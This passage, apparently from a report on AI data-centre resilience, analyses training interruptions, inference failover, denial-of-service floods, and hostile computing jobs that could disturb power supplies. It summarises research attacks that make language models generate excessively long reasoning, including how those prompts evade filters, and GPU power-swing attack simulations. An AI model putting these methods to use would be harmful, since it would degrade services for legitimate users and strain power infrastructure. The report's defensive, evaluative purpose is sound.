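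If each chip fails independently and at the same rate, the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips. Job size explains much, but not all, of the range. Lablup and Reflection had one interruption for every 27,000 to 29,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 51,000 for Llama 3 and 83,000 for Meta's later run. Lablup and Reflection used newer GPUs, which may have had more early problems. The companies also count interruptions differently.

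Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's later run, most often through faulty GPU memory. Accidental cooling failures caused only two of the 678 interruptions, although one such failure can stop many more machines than a faulty GPU does.

Larger jobs will need a different method. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If each recovery took ten minutes, training would advance only 44% of the time. This estimate may be pessimistic. At the failure rate of their 32,000-GPU run, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes and advance about 80% of the time. Neither calculation includes the work that must be repeated after a failure.

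The team's solution is to divide the job into groups that can continue without one another. In a test with 98,000 GPUs in 12 groups, the team shut down one group, and the others resumed after about three minutes. When the missing group rejoined, the others stalled for another 100 seconds or so. The paper calculates that this method would raise productive time from 44% to 80%, but the 80% figure appears to assume two fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. With the stalls measured in the test, productive time would be about 71%.

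Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further by letting the groups train at different speeds and combining their results in the background. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, 16 such groups kept 93% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for a single group that could shrink when chips failed. The simulation assumed each chip fails once a year, at least three times as often as in the real runs above.

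### How an attack differs from a random fault

The checkpoint formula is for faults that occur at random, and operators also assume that faults are independent when they decide how many spare machines to keep. Wan and colleagues keep enough spares to cover 99% of the cases their failure model predicts, or four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. That is sensible for broken GPUs, but an attack on a cooling loop or a power controller could stop a whole row or hall at once, and the job would have to wait for repairs or for machines from elsewhere.

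Accidents can have the same effect. Several power events made Reflection's entire fleet unusable, even though the company kept two spare servers in every rack. Spare machines help only if they do not share the failed power supply or cooling loop. Backup checkpoints have a similar weakness. ByteDance keeps copies in the memory and solid-state drives of other machines, and the copies in memory would disappear if all those machines lost power. Separate groups of machines offer more protection when they are in different places. Salpekar and colleagues spread theirs over four buildings, so most of the job could keep running if one building were lost.

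Interruptions at regular intervals can do more harm than random faults with the same average spacing. In the 19-minute example, a job needs about half an hour to restart, train until the next save and finish saving. If something stops the job every 25 minutes, it never reaches a new checkpoint and makes no progress. Random faults would leave some longer gaps in which it could advance. Saving more often makes the job less vulnerable, but it doesn't shorten the restart.

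Automatic restarts also fail when the cause persists. Lablup examined 12 series of automatic retries, and only four got training going again. In another five, every attempt failed from the start. An intruder who still has access could make restarts fail just as a persistent hardware fault does, and the operator would have to remove the intruder first.

An attacker gains much less from precise timing. Stopping the job just before a save destroys all 19 minutes of work since the last save, instead of the average 9.5 minutes.

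The formula also depends on detecting errors quickly. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) shows that the best interval is longer when errors go unnoticed for a significant time. By the time an error is found, the latest checkpoint may already contain it, so the operator has to return to an older one. Meta traced 37 interruptions to wrong calculations on seven servers, and some investigations took days. An intrusion could create similar doubt about which checkpoints are safe to use.

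An attacker would cause the largest loss by destroying every checkpoint, for example with ransomware. Reflection's run used about three million GPU-hours, excluding the days on which the cluster did other work. Repeating the whole run would cost $16 million to $32 million at the prices above, hundreds of times as much as an ordinary server failure. With a recent copy that the attacker could not reach, the operator would lose only the work done since that copy.

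### When an AI service stops

An interruption loses much less work in inference than in training, because each answer usually takes only seconds or minutes. *LUMEN* (2026) explains that when one group of GPUs fails, it loses the stored context of the conversations it was handling, and the service loses that group's capacity until the model has loaded again. Other copies of the model can process those conversations from the beginning if the service has kept the text.

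When an AI service is interrupted, users see errors or delays immediately. A provider can avoid this by sending requests to another site, and some do so routinely. *HACO* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock service can route requests among data centres in several regions, either worldwide or within one geographic area. The distance matters little, because sending a request to another region typically adds no more than 200 milliseconds, according to *SkyWalker* (2025).

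Spare accelerators are the harder requirement. If a service runs on n equal sites and loses one, the others can absorb its traffic only if they were using no more than (n − 1)/n of their capacity. Each site therefore has to keep half its accelerators free if there are two sites, or a fifth if there are five. *SkyWalker* explains that GPUs are so scarce that providers mostly reserve them under long-term contracts, so renting thousands more during an emergency may be impossible. Providers can save money by buying enough capacity for the worldwide peak instead of each region's separate peak, but this leaves less to spare when a region fails.

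Queues form well before capacity runs out. *WANSpec* (2026) reports more than 900,000 measurements, taken over three days, of requests sent from seven Amazon cloud regions to models in six. At times, a model on another continent responded sooner than a nearer one, most likely because the nearer GPUs were busy. Traffic redirected from a failed site would lengthen such queues if it arrived at a busy time.

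The best public evidence on failover comes from a Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which analysed 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025. Staff resolved many of them by redirecting traffic, moving work between servers or adding capacity. But about 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a whole site is lost. Redirecting traffic also depends on detecting the fault, and in many cases the system kept sending requests to software that could no longer answer them.

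### Can training simply wait?

A pause does less harm to a training run than to a bank or a hospital. Reflection paused a run for 1.7 days while its cluster was used for other work, then resumed it. The cooling failure described earlier kept traders around the world out of CME's markets for more than ten hours. A stop of that length would delay a training run by about half a day, and few people outside the company would notice.

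This argument is strong for short interruptions, but Reflection's pause was planned and its hardware still worked. An attacker chooses a less convenient time and may leave equipment to repair or checkpoints to verify. Waiting is also expensive at this scale because the GPUs in NVIDIA's example campus would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million an hour to rent.

Inference tolerates interruptions much less well than training does. If a hospital or bank relies on an AI service for urgent work, an outage at the AI data centre interrupts that work too. A company that both trains and serves models can protect its users by pausing a training job and giving its accelerators to the service. Reflection's scheduler already pauses less important jobs when a more important one needs machines. This only helps in an attack if the training cluster still works and can load the service's models and receive its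 traffic.

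## What does a denial-of-service attack do to an AI service?

A denial-of-service attack makes an AI service slow or unreachable, usually for minutes or hours, and rarely damages equipment. Floods of network traffic and web requests affect an AI service much as they do any other website. An attacker can also send short, valid prompts that make a model generate very long answers, so a few requests can use up a lot of accelerator time. Researchers have demonstrated this on small test servers, but no public evidence shows that it has stopped a large commercial service.

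### Floods of traffic and web requests

The simplest attack sends more data than the site's internet connection can carry, so routers drop legitimate packets along with the junk. Cloudflare (2026) estimates in its *DDoS Threat Report H1 2026* that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) can take most unprotected data centres offline, and one terabit per second (Tbps), or 1,000 Gbps, strains even major internet infrastructure. These are rules of thumb rather than test results, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, sells protection against such attacks.

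A firewall inside the data centre cannot help once the site's internet link is full. The site's internet provider or a filtering company has to discard the junk traffic before it reaches the link. Filtering companies receive the site's traffic at many locations, which spreads a flood over far more capacity than one site could afford. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes a record attack of 29.7 Tbps. Cloudflare's network has about 17 times that capacity, with 500 Tbps across more than 330 cities.

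Attackers can also flood the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates a service's name into a network address. If the service's DNS servers stop answering, users cannot find the service even though all its computers work. Attackers can use DNS to amplify traffic too, because a small query with a forged return address can send a much larger reply to the victim. DNS floods and DNS amplification together made up 34.3% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026.

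These floods cut users off from the accelerators without adding to the accelerators' workload. An inference cluster falls idle, but a training run with its data on site can continue.

A flood of web requests needs less bandwidth because it exhausts the web servers, login systems and databases behind the link. Each request may make a server check a password or load a stored conversation. The defence is an edge server, which the filtering company places between the users and the site. It accepts each connection, examines the request and either passes it on or blocks it. Many attacks are easy to recognise. Yoachimik and Pacheco found that nearly 70% of web-request attacks in the third quarter of 2025 came from networks of hijacked devices that Cloudflare already knew. About another 20% came from fake browsers or had other suspicious features.

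An AI service can also reject requests without a valid account before they reach an accelerator. A flood of these requests may therefore stop people from logging in while the accelerators are mostly idle. To overload the accelerators, an attacker needs requests that the service accepts.

### Why a few prompts can cost so much

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can process a whole prompt in one pass, but it generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass for each. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can generate tens of thousands of tokens in response to a one-line question.

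Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and its answers average 500 tokens. It generates 500,000 tokens a second. An attacker then adds 50 requests a second that each force the model to generate 10,000 tokens. These also come to 500,000 tokens a second, so the token load doubles although the number of requests has risen by only 5%. In general, if the extra requests are a fraction f of normal traffic and their answers are k times as long, the load grows by a factor of

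1 + fk

Memory use can grow even faster. Until an answer is complete, the server stores intermediate results for every token of the prompt and answer in the key-value (KV) cache. An answer that is 20 times as long takes up, on average, 20 times as much of this memory for 20 times as long. In the example, the memory needed for answers rises by a factor of 1 + 0.05 × 400, or 21. Prompts also occupy memory, so total use rises by a smaller factor. If every prompt were 1,000 tokens long, total KV-cache use would rise nearly sixfold.

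Limiting the number of requests per account gives little protection. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ten requests a minute as a typical limit for commercial services. Under that limit, the attacker in the example would need only 300 accounts.

The cost to the attacker depends on how the provider charges. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $1.50 per million output tokens in its calculations. At that price, 500,000 tokens a second would cost $2,700 an hour. Under a flat monthly subscription, the provider bears most of the computing cost. If the attacker uses stolen accounts, their owners may receive the bill.

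In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare prompts that require a lot of computation to older attacks that give a program an input it is unusually slow to process. Filters that count requests or measure their size often miss both. Gu and colleagues also point out that a request requiring more computation does not necessarily cause an outage. That depends on how much spare capacity the service has, whether it limits the length of answers, and whether delayed requests pile up.

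### What the experiments found

Researchers can reliably make models generate long answers, but the largest published increases come from favourable cases. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added text to ordinary questions to make models keep doubting their own reasoning. On school-level maths problems, a small DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters went from 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times as many. The same method made answers only 7.8 times as long for gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 times as long for QwQ-32b, both larger models. It also required access to each model's internal workings, which outsiders do not have for closed commercial models. A version without such access made answers at most 18.5 times as long.

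*ReasoningBomb* (2026) used a different method, training one model to write short puzzles that would keep other models busy. Across ten models, including three commercial ones, the most effective set of puzzles produced an average of 18,759 tokens, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions and about 11,900 for competition maths problems. Because the attack prompts produced only about 1.6 times as many tokens as difficult legitimate work, they are hard to recognise. In a test on one model, filters that examined both the prompt and the start of the answer caught just 1.6% of them.

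Whether long answers delay other users is a separate question, and the experiments disagree:

| Study | Set-up | Hostile requests | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasoningBomb* | Simulated service on eight A100 GPUs, one request at a time | 10% of traffic | Ordinary requests completed fell from 8.5 to 4.3 a minute |
| Li and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards | 10 a minute | Memory ran out after about 80 prompts, and many requests failed |
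| Miao and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on an A800 GPU | 10% of 20 requests a minute | First token took two to three times as long to arrive |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B on an L40S GPU | 50–75% of traffic | First token took 3–5.7% longer to arrive |

The disagreement comes mainly from how the server shares its accelerators. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, in which it generates many answers at once and admits a waiting request as soon as another finishes. A very long answer therefore takes up one place among many without holding up the rest. The simulation in *ReasoningBomb* had no batching, so every ordinary request had to wait behind the hostile ones. Its headline result, that 10% of the requests took 64.3% of the computing time, illustrates the asymmetry well but is a poor prediction for a modern service.

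Continuous batching stops protecting users when memory runs out. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that kept the KV cache nearly full, so the server could not admit new requests and repeatedly had to interrupt answers in progress and restore them later. On one GPU, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds with Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with Gemma 3 12B. The server used default settings, with no memory limit for each user and a strict first-come, first-served queue.

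Even long-answer prompts that did not target memory sometimes had a large effect in these later tests. One existing method increased the wait for Gemma's first token from 0.13 to 10.6 seconds. Wang and colleagues call such methods largely ineffective against modern serving software, but their results suggest that this is true only while the server has free memory.

Miao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In one test, the attack raised the wait for the first token from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which few users would notice, and the KV cache was only about 17% full.

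Larger services are harder to overwhelm for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues kept their attack at the same strength and spread the model over more GPUs, four GPUs greatly reduced the delay and eight neutralised the attack. Li and colleagues needed ten prompts a minute to exhaust four gaming cards. If the requirement grew in proportion, exhausting 40,000 such cards would take 100,000 prompts a minute, or 10,000 accounts sending ten each. An attacker would therefore need considerable resources and would be easier to notice, though fewer accounts could be enough if the service was already close to capacity.

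Attack prompts written for one model also do not always work on others. Most of the prompts that Li and colleagues developed for one model produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, although they often worked on models trained with the same DeepSeek data. The puzzles in *ReasoningBomb* worked on a wider range of models.

### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the problem of attribution

The best-known attacks on AI services appear to have been conventional floods of traffic. On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models, had repeated outages. On its status page, OpenAI attributed them to an abnormal traffic pattern that resembled a DDoS attack, but it did not give the attack's size. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, and in October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it.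 Legitimate use was also heavy at the time of the outages. OpenAI had announced new features two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that demand would probably make the service unstable.

On 27 January 2025, just as its R1 model became famous, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said on its status page that it was under large-scale malicious attack. It restricted new registrations, but existing users could still log in. DeepSeek did not identify the attackers or the method.

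Security companies supplied more detail from their own monitoring. NSFOCUS reported attacks on DeepSeek's chat website on 20 January, the day R1 came out, and three waves of traffic against its API on 25, 26 and 27 January, which lasted 35 minutes on average. It said the attackers used traffic amplification. XLab, a Chinese research laboratory that tracks botnets, reported that attackers later turned to web requests and that two botnets joined the attacks on 30 January. These observations are consistent with DeepSeek's statement, but they do not show how much of the disruption the attacks caused. DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so the service also had a sudden influx of real users.

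DeepSeek suffered another outage in March 2026, and its cause remains unexplained. An attack is plausible given the company's history, but a failed software update, a hardware fault or a shortage of accelerators would produce the same errors for users. An outage is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless the operator or an independent observer can describe the hostile traffic.

Even engineers with full access to a network can mistake an internal fault for a DDoS attack. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file for Cloudflare's bot-identification system caused its network to fail, making ChatGPT and many other services unreachable. Cloudflare's staff first suspected a very large DDoS attack.

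### How many attacks there are now

In its *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3*, Cloudflare (2026) counts 18.2 million network-layer attacks between July and September, which target the links and basic connections beneath the web. Most were short and small, with 96% ending in under ten minutes and 98% staying below 1 Gbps. Cloudflare also blocked 14.4 trillion hostile web requests, an average of about 1.8 million a second across its network.

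Press accounts give different growth rates for the number of attacks because they compare the total with different quarters. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) measures the rise from 13.2 million attacks in the previous quarter. *Cloudflare Blocks 8,200 DDoS Attacks per Hour as Threats Surge* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives a rise of 208%, which is correct when measured from the 5.9 million attacks in the same quarter of 2025.

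Cloudflare's report gives the same yearly growth figure, 208%, for all network-layer attacks and for those that were both short and small. The second figure is probably a mistake, because short, small attacks must have grown faster than the total. They made up at least 94% of attacks in the latest quarter but at most 89% a year earlier, when only 89% of attacks ended in under ten minutes.

Cloudflare blocked 251 very large attacks (above 1 Tbps) in the third quarter, down 69% from 805 in the second. Cloudflare suggests that police action may be the reason. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice and its international partners disrupted four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. These were networks of hijacked internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers.

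Akamai, another filtering company that helped with the operation, estimates that Aisuru and KimWolf controlled one to four million devices and launched attacks of more than 30 Tbps. According to court documents that Akamai cites, Aisuru's operators issued more than 200,000 attack commands, and some attackers demanded money from their victims. Yoachimik and Pacheco wrote in 2025 that distributors rented out parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

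The takedowns may have contributed to the fall, but large attacks increased first. Cloudflare's figures imply 130 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026. The number rose sixfold in the second quarter, after the takedowns, and in the third quarter it was still almost twice the first-quarter figure. New botnets such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot have also appeared. Small attacks kept increasing even though police in 21 countries had acted against websites that sell DDoS attacks and had taken down 53 internet domains.

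Cloudflare counts attacks it blocked on its own network, so its figures measure attempts rather than disruption. Few statistics cover AI companies separately. Yoachimik and Pacheco reported that hostile web traffic to a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% in one month, September 2025, but they did not report whether any of the services slowed down.

### Defences and their cost to legitimate users

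Edge filtering has to be automatic because most floods end before staff can respond. It stops most crude attacks, but it can also block people who share a network address with an infected device. An API can't easily ask suspicious visitors to solve a puzzle, as a website can, because its legitimate customers are also programs. Services that rely on the same filtering company can also fail together, as Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 showed.

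Authentication keeps anonymous requests from reaching the accelerators. Checking phone numbers or payment cards makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts, but it also inconveniences legitimate new users. During the attacks of January 2025, DeepSeek temporarily accepted new registrations only from people with Chinese phone numbers.

**Token budgets** limit how much work an account can demand, not how many requests it can send. In the earlier example, a budget of 10,000 tokens a minute would raise the number of accounts the attacker needs from 300 to 3,000. A typical user who sent ten requests a minute would need only 5,000 tokens and wouldn't notice the limit. But a single request involving a long document or a difficult program might reach it.

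Services can also cap the length of each answer. In the *ReasoningBomb* simulation, lowering the cap from about 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced the attackers' share of computing time from 64.3% to 27.4%. But the study's competition maths problems needed about 11,900 tokens on average, so a cap of 4,000 would cut off many legitimate answers. Li and colleagues had to lower the cap to 128 tokens, less than a typical page of text, before their small server ran normally under attack.

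A cap must also apply before the accelerator does the work. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a compute-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. If a model generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning, shortening the visible answer afterwards doesn't reduce the work the accelerator has done.

AI agents carry out tasks by repeatedly calling models and other tools. Each call may stay within its own limit while the total becomes excessive, so agents need a budget for the whole task. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the software running the agent should set and enforce this budget, so that a manipulated model cannot increase it.

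**Admission control** determines which requests enter the accelerators and how long they may stay. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that let each request generate a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, before returning to the queue. This kept the service running during an attack from one user, but slowed legitimate tasks that needed long answers. They also expected it to struggle if many attackers acted at once. Wang and colleagues recommend memory quotas for each customer, and queues that let a small request go ahead of a large one that does not yet fit. They warn that a scheduler that favours short requests too strongly can leave legitimate long ones waiting indefinitely.

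Miao and colleagues compared several defences on a simulated service. The number of requests in progress shows how much work had piled up:

| Defence | Requests in progress |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack without a defence | 17.4 |
| Cap on answer length | 6.2 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 |
| Blocking the attacker's network address | 7.4 |
| Detecting repetitive answers | 9.1 |
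| Request limit for each user | 16.4 |
| Address blocking when the attacker changes addresses | 19.3 |

Defences that limited the amount of work helped more than those that counted requests, and address blocking failed once the attacker switched addresses. No single defence restored normal service, and the test did not measure combinations, which most providers would use. Repetition detection may be less dependable than it appeared in this test, because in Li and colleagues' experiment it only delayed the collapse by several tens of prompts.

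Spare accelerators protect against all costly prompts, whatever their form, but they are expensive and scarce.

### Why floods rarely reach cooling and power controls

A flood of traffic sent to an AI service's public addresses stops at the internet link, the edge servers, the web servers or the accelerators, none of which normally forwards users' traffic to a chiller or a circuit breaker. In a well-segmented site, the building management system runs on a separate network with private addresses that outsiders cannot reach. The controllers also work locally, so a coolant distribution unit can keep adjusting its pumps when the internet connection fails.

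Poor segmentation weakens this protection. If remote monitoring shares an internet connection with the public service, a flood could stop off-site engineers from seeing temperature readings and alarms, although the local controllers would keep working. If the two networks share a switch or firewall, overloading it could delay messages between the computing equipment and the building's systems. A controller with its own public address is even more exposed, because an attacker could flood it directly and such devices often have little processing power.

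Even without any of these connections, prompts that require heavy computation can change how much electricity the accelerators use and how much heat they produce. The controllers then handle a different load, but the attacker's traffic doesn't reach them.

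## Can hostile computing jobs disturb the electricity supply?

Hostile jobs can change how much electricity an AI data centre uses, but there is no public record of anyone disrupting a power supply this way. A flood of requests can push a site past its power budget, and control software then slows the accelerators. In simulations, a customer who makes many GPUs raise and lower their power together can destabilise a small local power system. The largest disturbances data centres have caused on real grids have been accidents in which they disconnected themselves and gigawatts of demand disappeared at once.

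Attacks that use hostile computing jobs are a borderline case of conventional cyberattack. The attacker needs no malware or exploit, only ordinary access to computing, such as a rented cluster or an account with an AI service, and the resulting harm is electrical.

### How computing becomes electrical load

A chip uses much of its electricity to switch transistors on and off. The power this takes is roughly

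P = aCV²f

where a is the share of transistors that switch in each clock cycle, C is their total electrical capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. While a GPU waits for data, few transistors switch, and the GPU may also lower its clock speed and voltage to save energy. When the calculation resumes, all of these rise together, so the power can jump within milliseconds.

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) cites measurements of an NVIDIA V100, an older GPU, that drew nearly 170 watts while calculating and whose power changed by almost 1 kW per second. The paper extrapolates this to more than 1,000 MW per second for a whole data centre, but that would take about a million such GPUs changing power at exactly the same time. With 100,000 GPUs, the rate would be 100 MW per second, and the change would last less than a fifth of a second because together they draw only 17 MW.

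Synchronisation between chips matters more than the speed of any single chip. Suppose the power draw of 10,000 GPUs varies by about 300 watts each. If they vary independently, the total typically varies by 300 × √10,000 watts, or 30 kW. If they vary in step, as in a large training run, the total varies by 3 MW, a hundred times as much.

Power swings are most dangerous when they repeat at a rate at which the power system tends to oscillate, because each swing then adds to the one before. Song and colleagues list these forced oscillations among the main ways an AI data centre's power system can become unstable. In 2025, scientists from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that AI power swings can "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

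Grid authorities have already seen oscillations from large computing loads. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes significant oscillations that develop in seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond, but it does not attribute them to attackers.

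### Pushing a site past its power budget

A server cannot draw more than its maximum power, however many requests it receives. If the electrical supply can carry every server at its maximum, a flood of requests cannot push the site beyond the load it was designed for. The danger comes from power oversubscription, which means connecting more equipment than the supply could run at full power. Operators do this because unused supply capacity is expensive.

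If a 10 MW supply feeds servers with a combined peak of 12 MW, the servers draw 9 MW at 75% of that peak, which leaves a margin of 1 MW. At 90% they would draw 10.8 MW, so control software has to cap their power. They reach the supply's limit at 83%, which is the supply divided by the combined peak. On the figures given earlier, NVIDIA's example campus is also oversubscribed, and its software has to intervene before the racks reach 79% of their combined rating.

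Prompts that make a model generate very long answers could in principle use up such a margin. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which hostile requests increase a data centre's computing work by 53.5% and its power use by 21.4%. The same percentage increase in power would take the 9 MW site to 10.9 MW. But the calculation assumes this conversion from work to power, and the accelerators must have enough idle capacity to do the extra work. If they are already busy, the requests wait in a queue and power use hardly changes.

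Capping protects the supply but slows the servers. Going from 10.8 MW to 10 MW means cutting their power by 7.4%. Their speed usually falls by a smaller percentage, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage and power depends on the square of the voltage. Users would notice somewhat longer waits. If the cap applies equally to every server, the attacker's requests also slow down everyone else's work.

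An outage would require a second failure, such as the capping software reacting too slowly or using a wrong reading, and a breaker would then have to disconnect part of the load. Overload protection allows more time for a small excess than for a large one, so an 8% overload leaves longer to correct the problem than a short circuit would. A request flood could therefore realistically slow an oversubscribed site, but is unlikely to black it out.

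### Swinging the load on purpose

Ji and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the timing of a data centre's electrical load rather than its total. The attacker is a paying customer of a shared data centre who needs no administrator rights and runs permitted programs that make many GPUs alternate rapidly between high and low power. The study combined simulations of a power system with tests on real equipment, and its best-known results come from the simulations.

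The simulated system had a load of 1 MW, about a quarter of it from GPUs and the rest from background uses such as household appliances. Solar panels and batteries supplied part of the electricity through inverters. A conventional generator has a heavy rotor whose momentum resists sudden changes, whereas an inverter depends on fast control software. The attack had more effect as the share of inverter-based supply rose.

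One measure of the effect was total harmonic distortion. Ideally, the current in a mains supply follows a smooth wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second. Equipment that draws current unevenly adds harmonics, which are waves at multiples of that frequency. If I₁ is the strength of the main wave and I₂, I₃ and so on are the strengths of the harmonics, the distortion is

√(I₂² + I₃² + …) / I₁

With 1,000 synchronised GPUs and 90% inverter-based supply, the distortion reached 46.8%. With only 10% inverter-based supply, it was still 19.6%, above the 13% guideline the study uses.

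Harmonics combine with the main wave as squares, so harmonic distortion of 46.8% makes the total current √(1 + 0.468²), or about 1.10, times the main wave. Heating in a simple conductor rises with the square of the current, so it increases by about 22%. That could shorten the life of transformers and power supplies, or overheat equipment already near its limit. Ji and colleagues overstate the effect when they interpret 46.8% as meaning that nearly half the current does no useful work, which would require the current to nearly double.

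The study's second measure was the damping ratio, written ζ, which describes whether an oscillation fades or grows after a disturbance. With each cycle, the size of the oscillation changes by a factor of

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

Oscillations fade when the damping ratio is positive and grow when it is negative. With 200 GPUs and 90% inverter-based supply, the ratio was 0.46, so only about 4% of an oscillation would remain after one cycle. With 1,000 GPUs, it was −0.27, and an oscillation would grow almost sixfold in each cycle until equipment reached its limits or protection disconnected it. At 50% inverter-based supply, the attack needed 400 GPUs to exceed the distortion guideline and 900 to breach the stability limit.

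The physical test was much smaller. It used three workstations with six GPUs on a test network of about 8 kW, with roughly 40% of the power coming from simulated solar panels and a real inverter. Capacitors in the servers' power supplies, which store energy briefly, absorbed much of the fastest variation. But some slower variation got through, and the UPS amplified part of it. The ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit.

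The test therefore confirms that software can disturb the equipment that supplies its power, even through several intermediate stages, although those stages change the disturbance a great deal. Because the test used only six GPUs in workstations, it cannot establish what thousands would do in an AI data centre, where the racks, batteries and power supplies are different.

Ji and colleagues also argue that the disturbance could in turn cut power to the computers by tripping protective relays. Under one standard relay curve, a relay trips within about two seconds if the current doubles. The harmonic distortion they simulated would not double the current by itself, so a trip would need a larger overall increase or a relay with very little margin.

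### Combining hostile requests with a hacked inverter

Yu and colleagues simulated an AI data centre supplied by a microgrid, a small power system with its own sources. The microgrid had solar panels, a battery and a connection to the main grid. The simulated attacker sent the AI service requests that required heavy computation and also broke into the solar inverter's control interface to change its settings. Yu and colleagues limited the requests to changing the data centre's power draw by at most 15%, and the inverter changes to ones too small to trigger protection immediately.

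Neither the hostile requests nor the inverter tampering destabilised the system alone, and oscillations died away. When the attacker combined the two at a vulnerable moment, oscillations grew fast enough to double in about a second. In a more detailed simulation of one such attack, the inverter's frequency swung between 37.80 and 61.35 Hz instead of staying near 50 Hz. When the attack came at a less vulnerable moment, the frequency stayed between 49.79 and 50.65 Hz.

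Those moments were rare. The researchers examined 7,200 one-minute points over five days, allowing for errors in the solar forecast and the data centre's response. At 66% of the points, at least one of the possible conditions led to instability, but only 41 points, or 0.6%, met the study's 90% threshold for confidence that an attack could succeed. An attacker would have to predict these short periods from measurements taken inside the power system.

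The load in this study was only 20 to 25 kW, about a tenth of what one current AI rack can draw. The study based the load's electrical behaviour partly on measurements from a university data centre, not an AI cluster. Real inverters and generators would normally disconnect before the frequency fell to 37.8 Hz, which would cut the power but protect the equipment.

Much of the danger comes from breaking into the inverter, which is an attack on operational technology. Someone who can already change an inverter's settings might find a simpler way to interrupt the supply, such as switching the inverter off. The study supports keeping outsiders away from inverter controls, but it gives little reason to fear hostile prompts alone.

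### What the simulations leave out

The 1,000 GPUs in *Bit2Watt* followed the same pattern at exactly the same time. Ji and colleagues call this a worst case and acknowledge that their main simulation left out differences between devices and communication delays. They calculated separately that timing errors of well under a millisecond would weaken the combined power swing by about a fifth, and note that an attacker could compensate by using more GPUs.

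The simulated load also has a flaw that exaggerates the result. The formula for the GPUs' power, as printed, is negative for about two-fifths of each cycle, as if the GPUs were feeding electricity back into the supply, which real GPUs do not do. The formula therefore gives a swing of 400 kW, although the GPUs' peak power is 250 kW.

Batteries and filters could reduce the effect further. Ji and colleagues recommend both, along with supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but absorb and release it faster. Batteries do not guarantee stability, since Yu and colleagues' microgrid also had one. A battery connects to the supply through an inverter, which needs well-chosen control settings.

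The attacker must also control enough of the load. In *Bit2Watt*, the hostile GPUs made up about a quarter of a 1 MW system. That is about 250 kW, roughly the power of one current AI rack. In NVIDIA's example campus, which has a 240 MW budget, a quarter would be 60 MW, or about 260 racks at 227 kW each. A customer who rented one rack there would control about 0.1% of the load.

The American Security Project's policy report *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that attackers could use workload scheduling to create surges or drops of more than 100 MW at a single facility, but it describes no case of this happening. With GB300 racks of 136 kW each, a 100 MW swing would require at least 53,000 GPUs to go from full power to nothing. Renting that many would cost about $290,000 to $570,000 an hour at the prices quoted earlier, and the provider would know a customer of that size well.

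An intruder in the management plane could use the scheduler to control other customers' jobs without renting any machines. This is a more plausible way to cause a 100 MW swing in power demand, but it requires breaking into the cluster's control software. Outsiders have even less influence at a site that serves a single AI company, because they can usually send prompts to its models but cannot run their own programs on whole racks.

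The scheduler may also prevent ordinary customers from choosing which racks a job uses, and a provider can set a quota or bring machines into the job gradually. Splitting a job between buildings with separate electrical supplies reduces the swing in demand on each supply. These measures are imperfect because large training jobs need many GPUs close together and legitimately run them in step.

*Bit2Watt* simulates a blackout across a European transmission network. A local disturbance to 2% of total load spreads through 13 stages, disconnects 1,238 lines and cuts off 81% of demand. The simulation shows how a cascade could develop if protection equipment responded badly, but it starts from a loss that no ordinary customer could cause. Real grids have survived sudden losses of several gigawatts.

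### When data centres leave the grid

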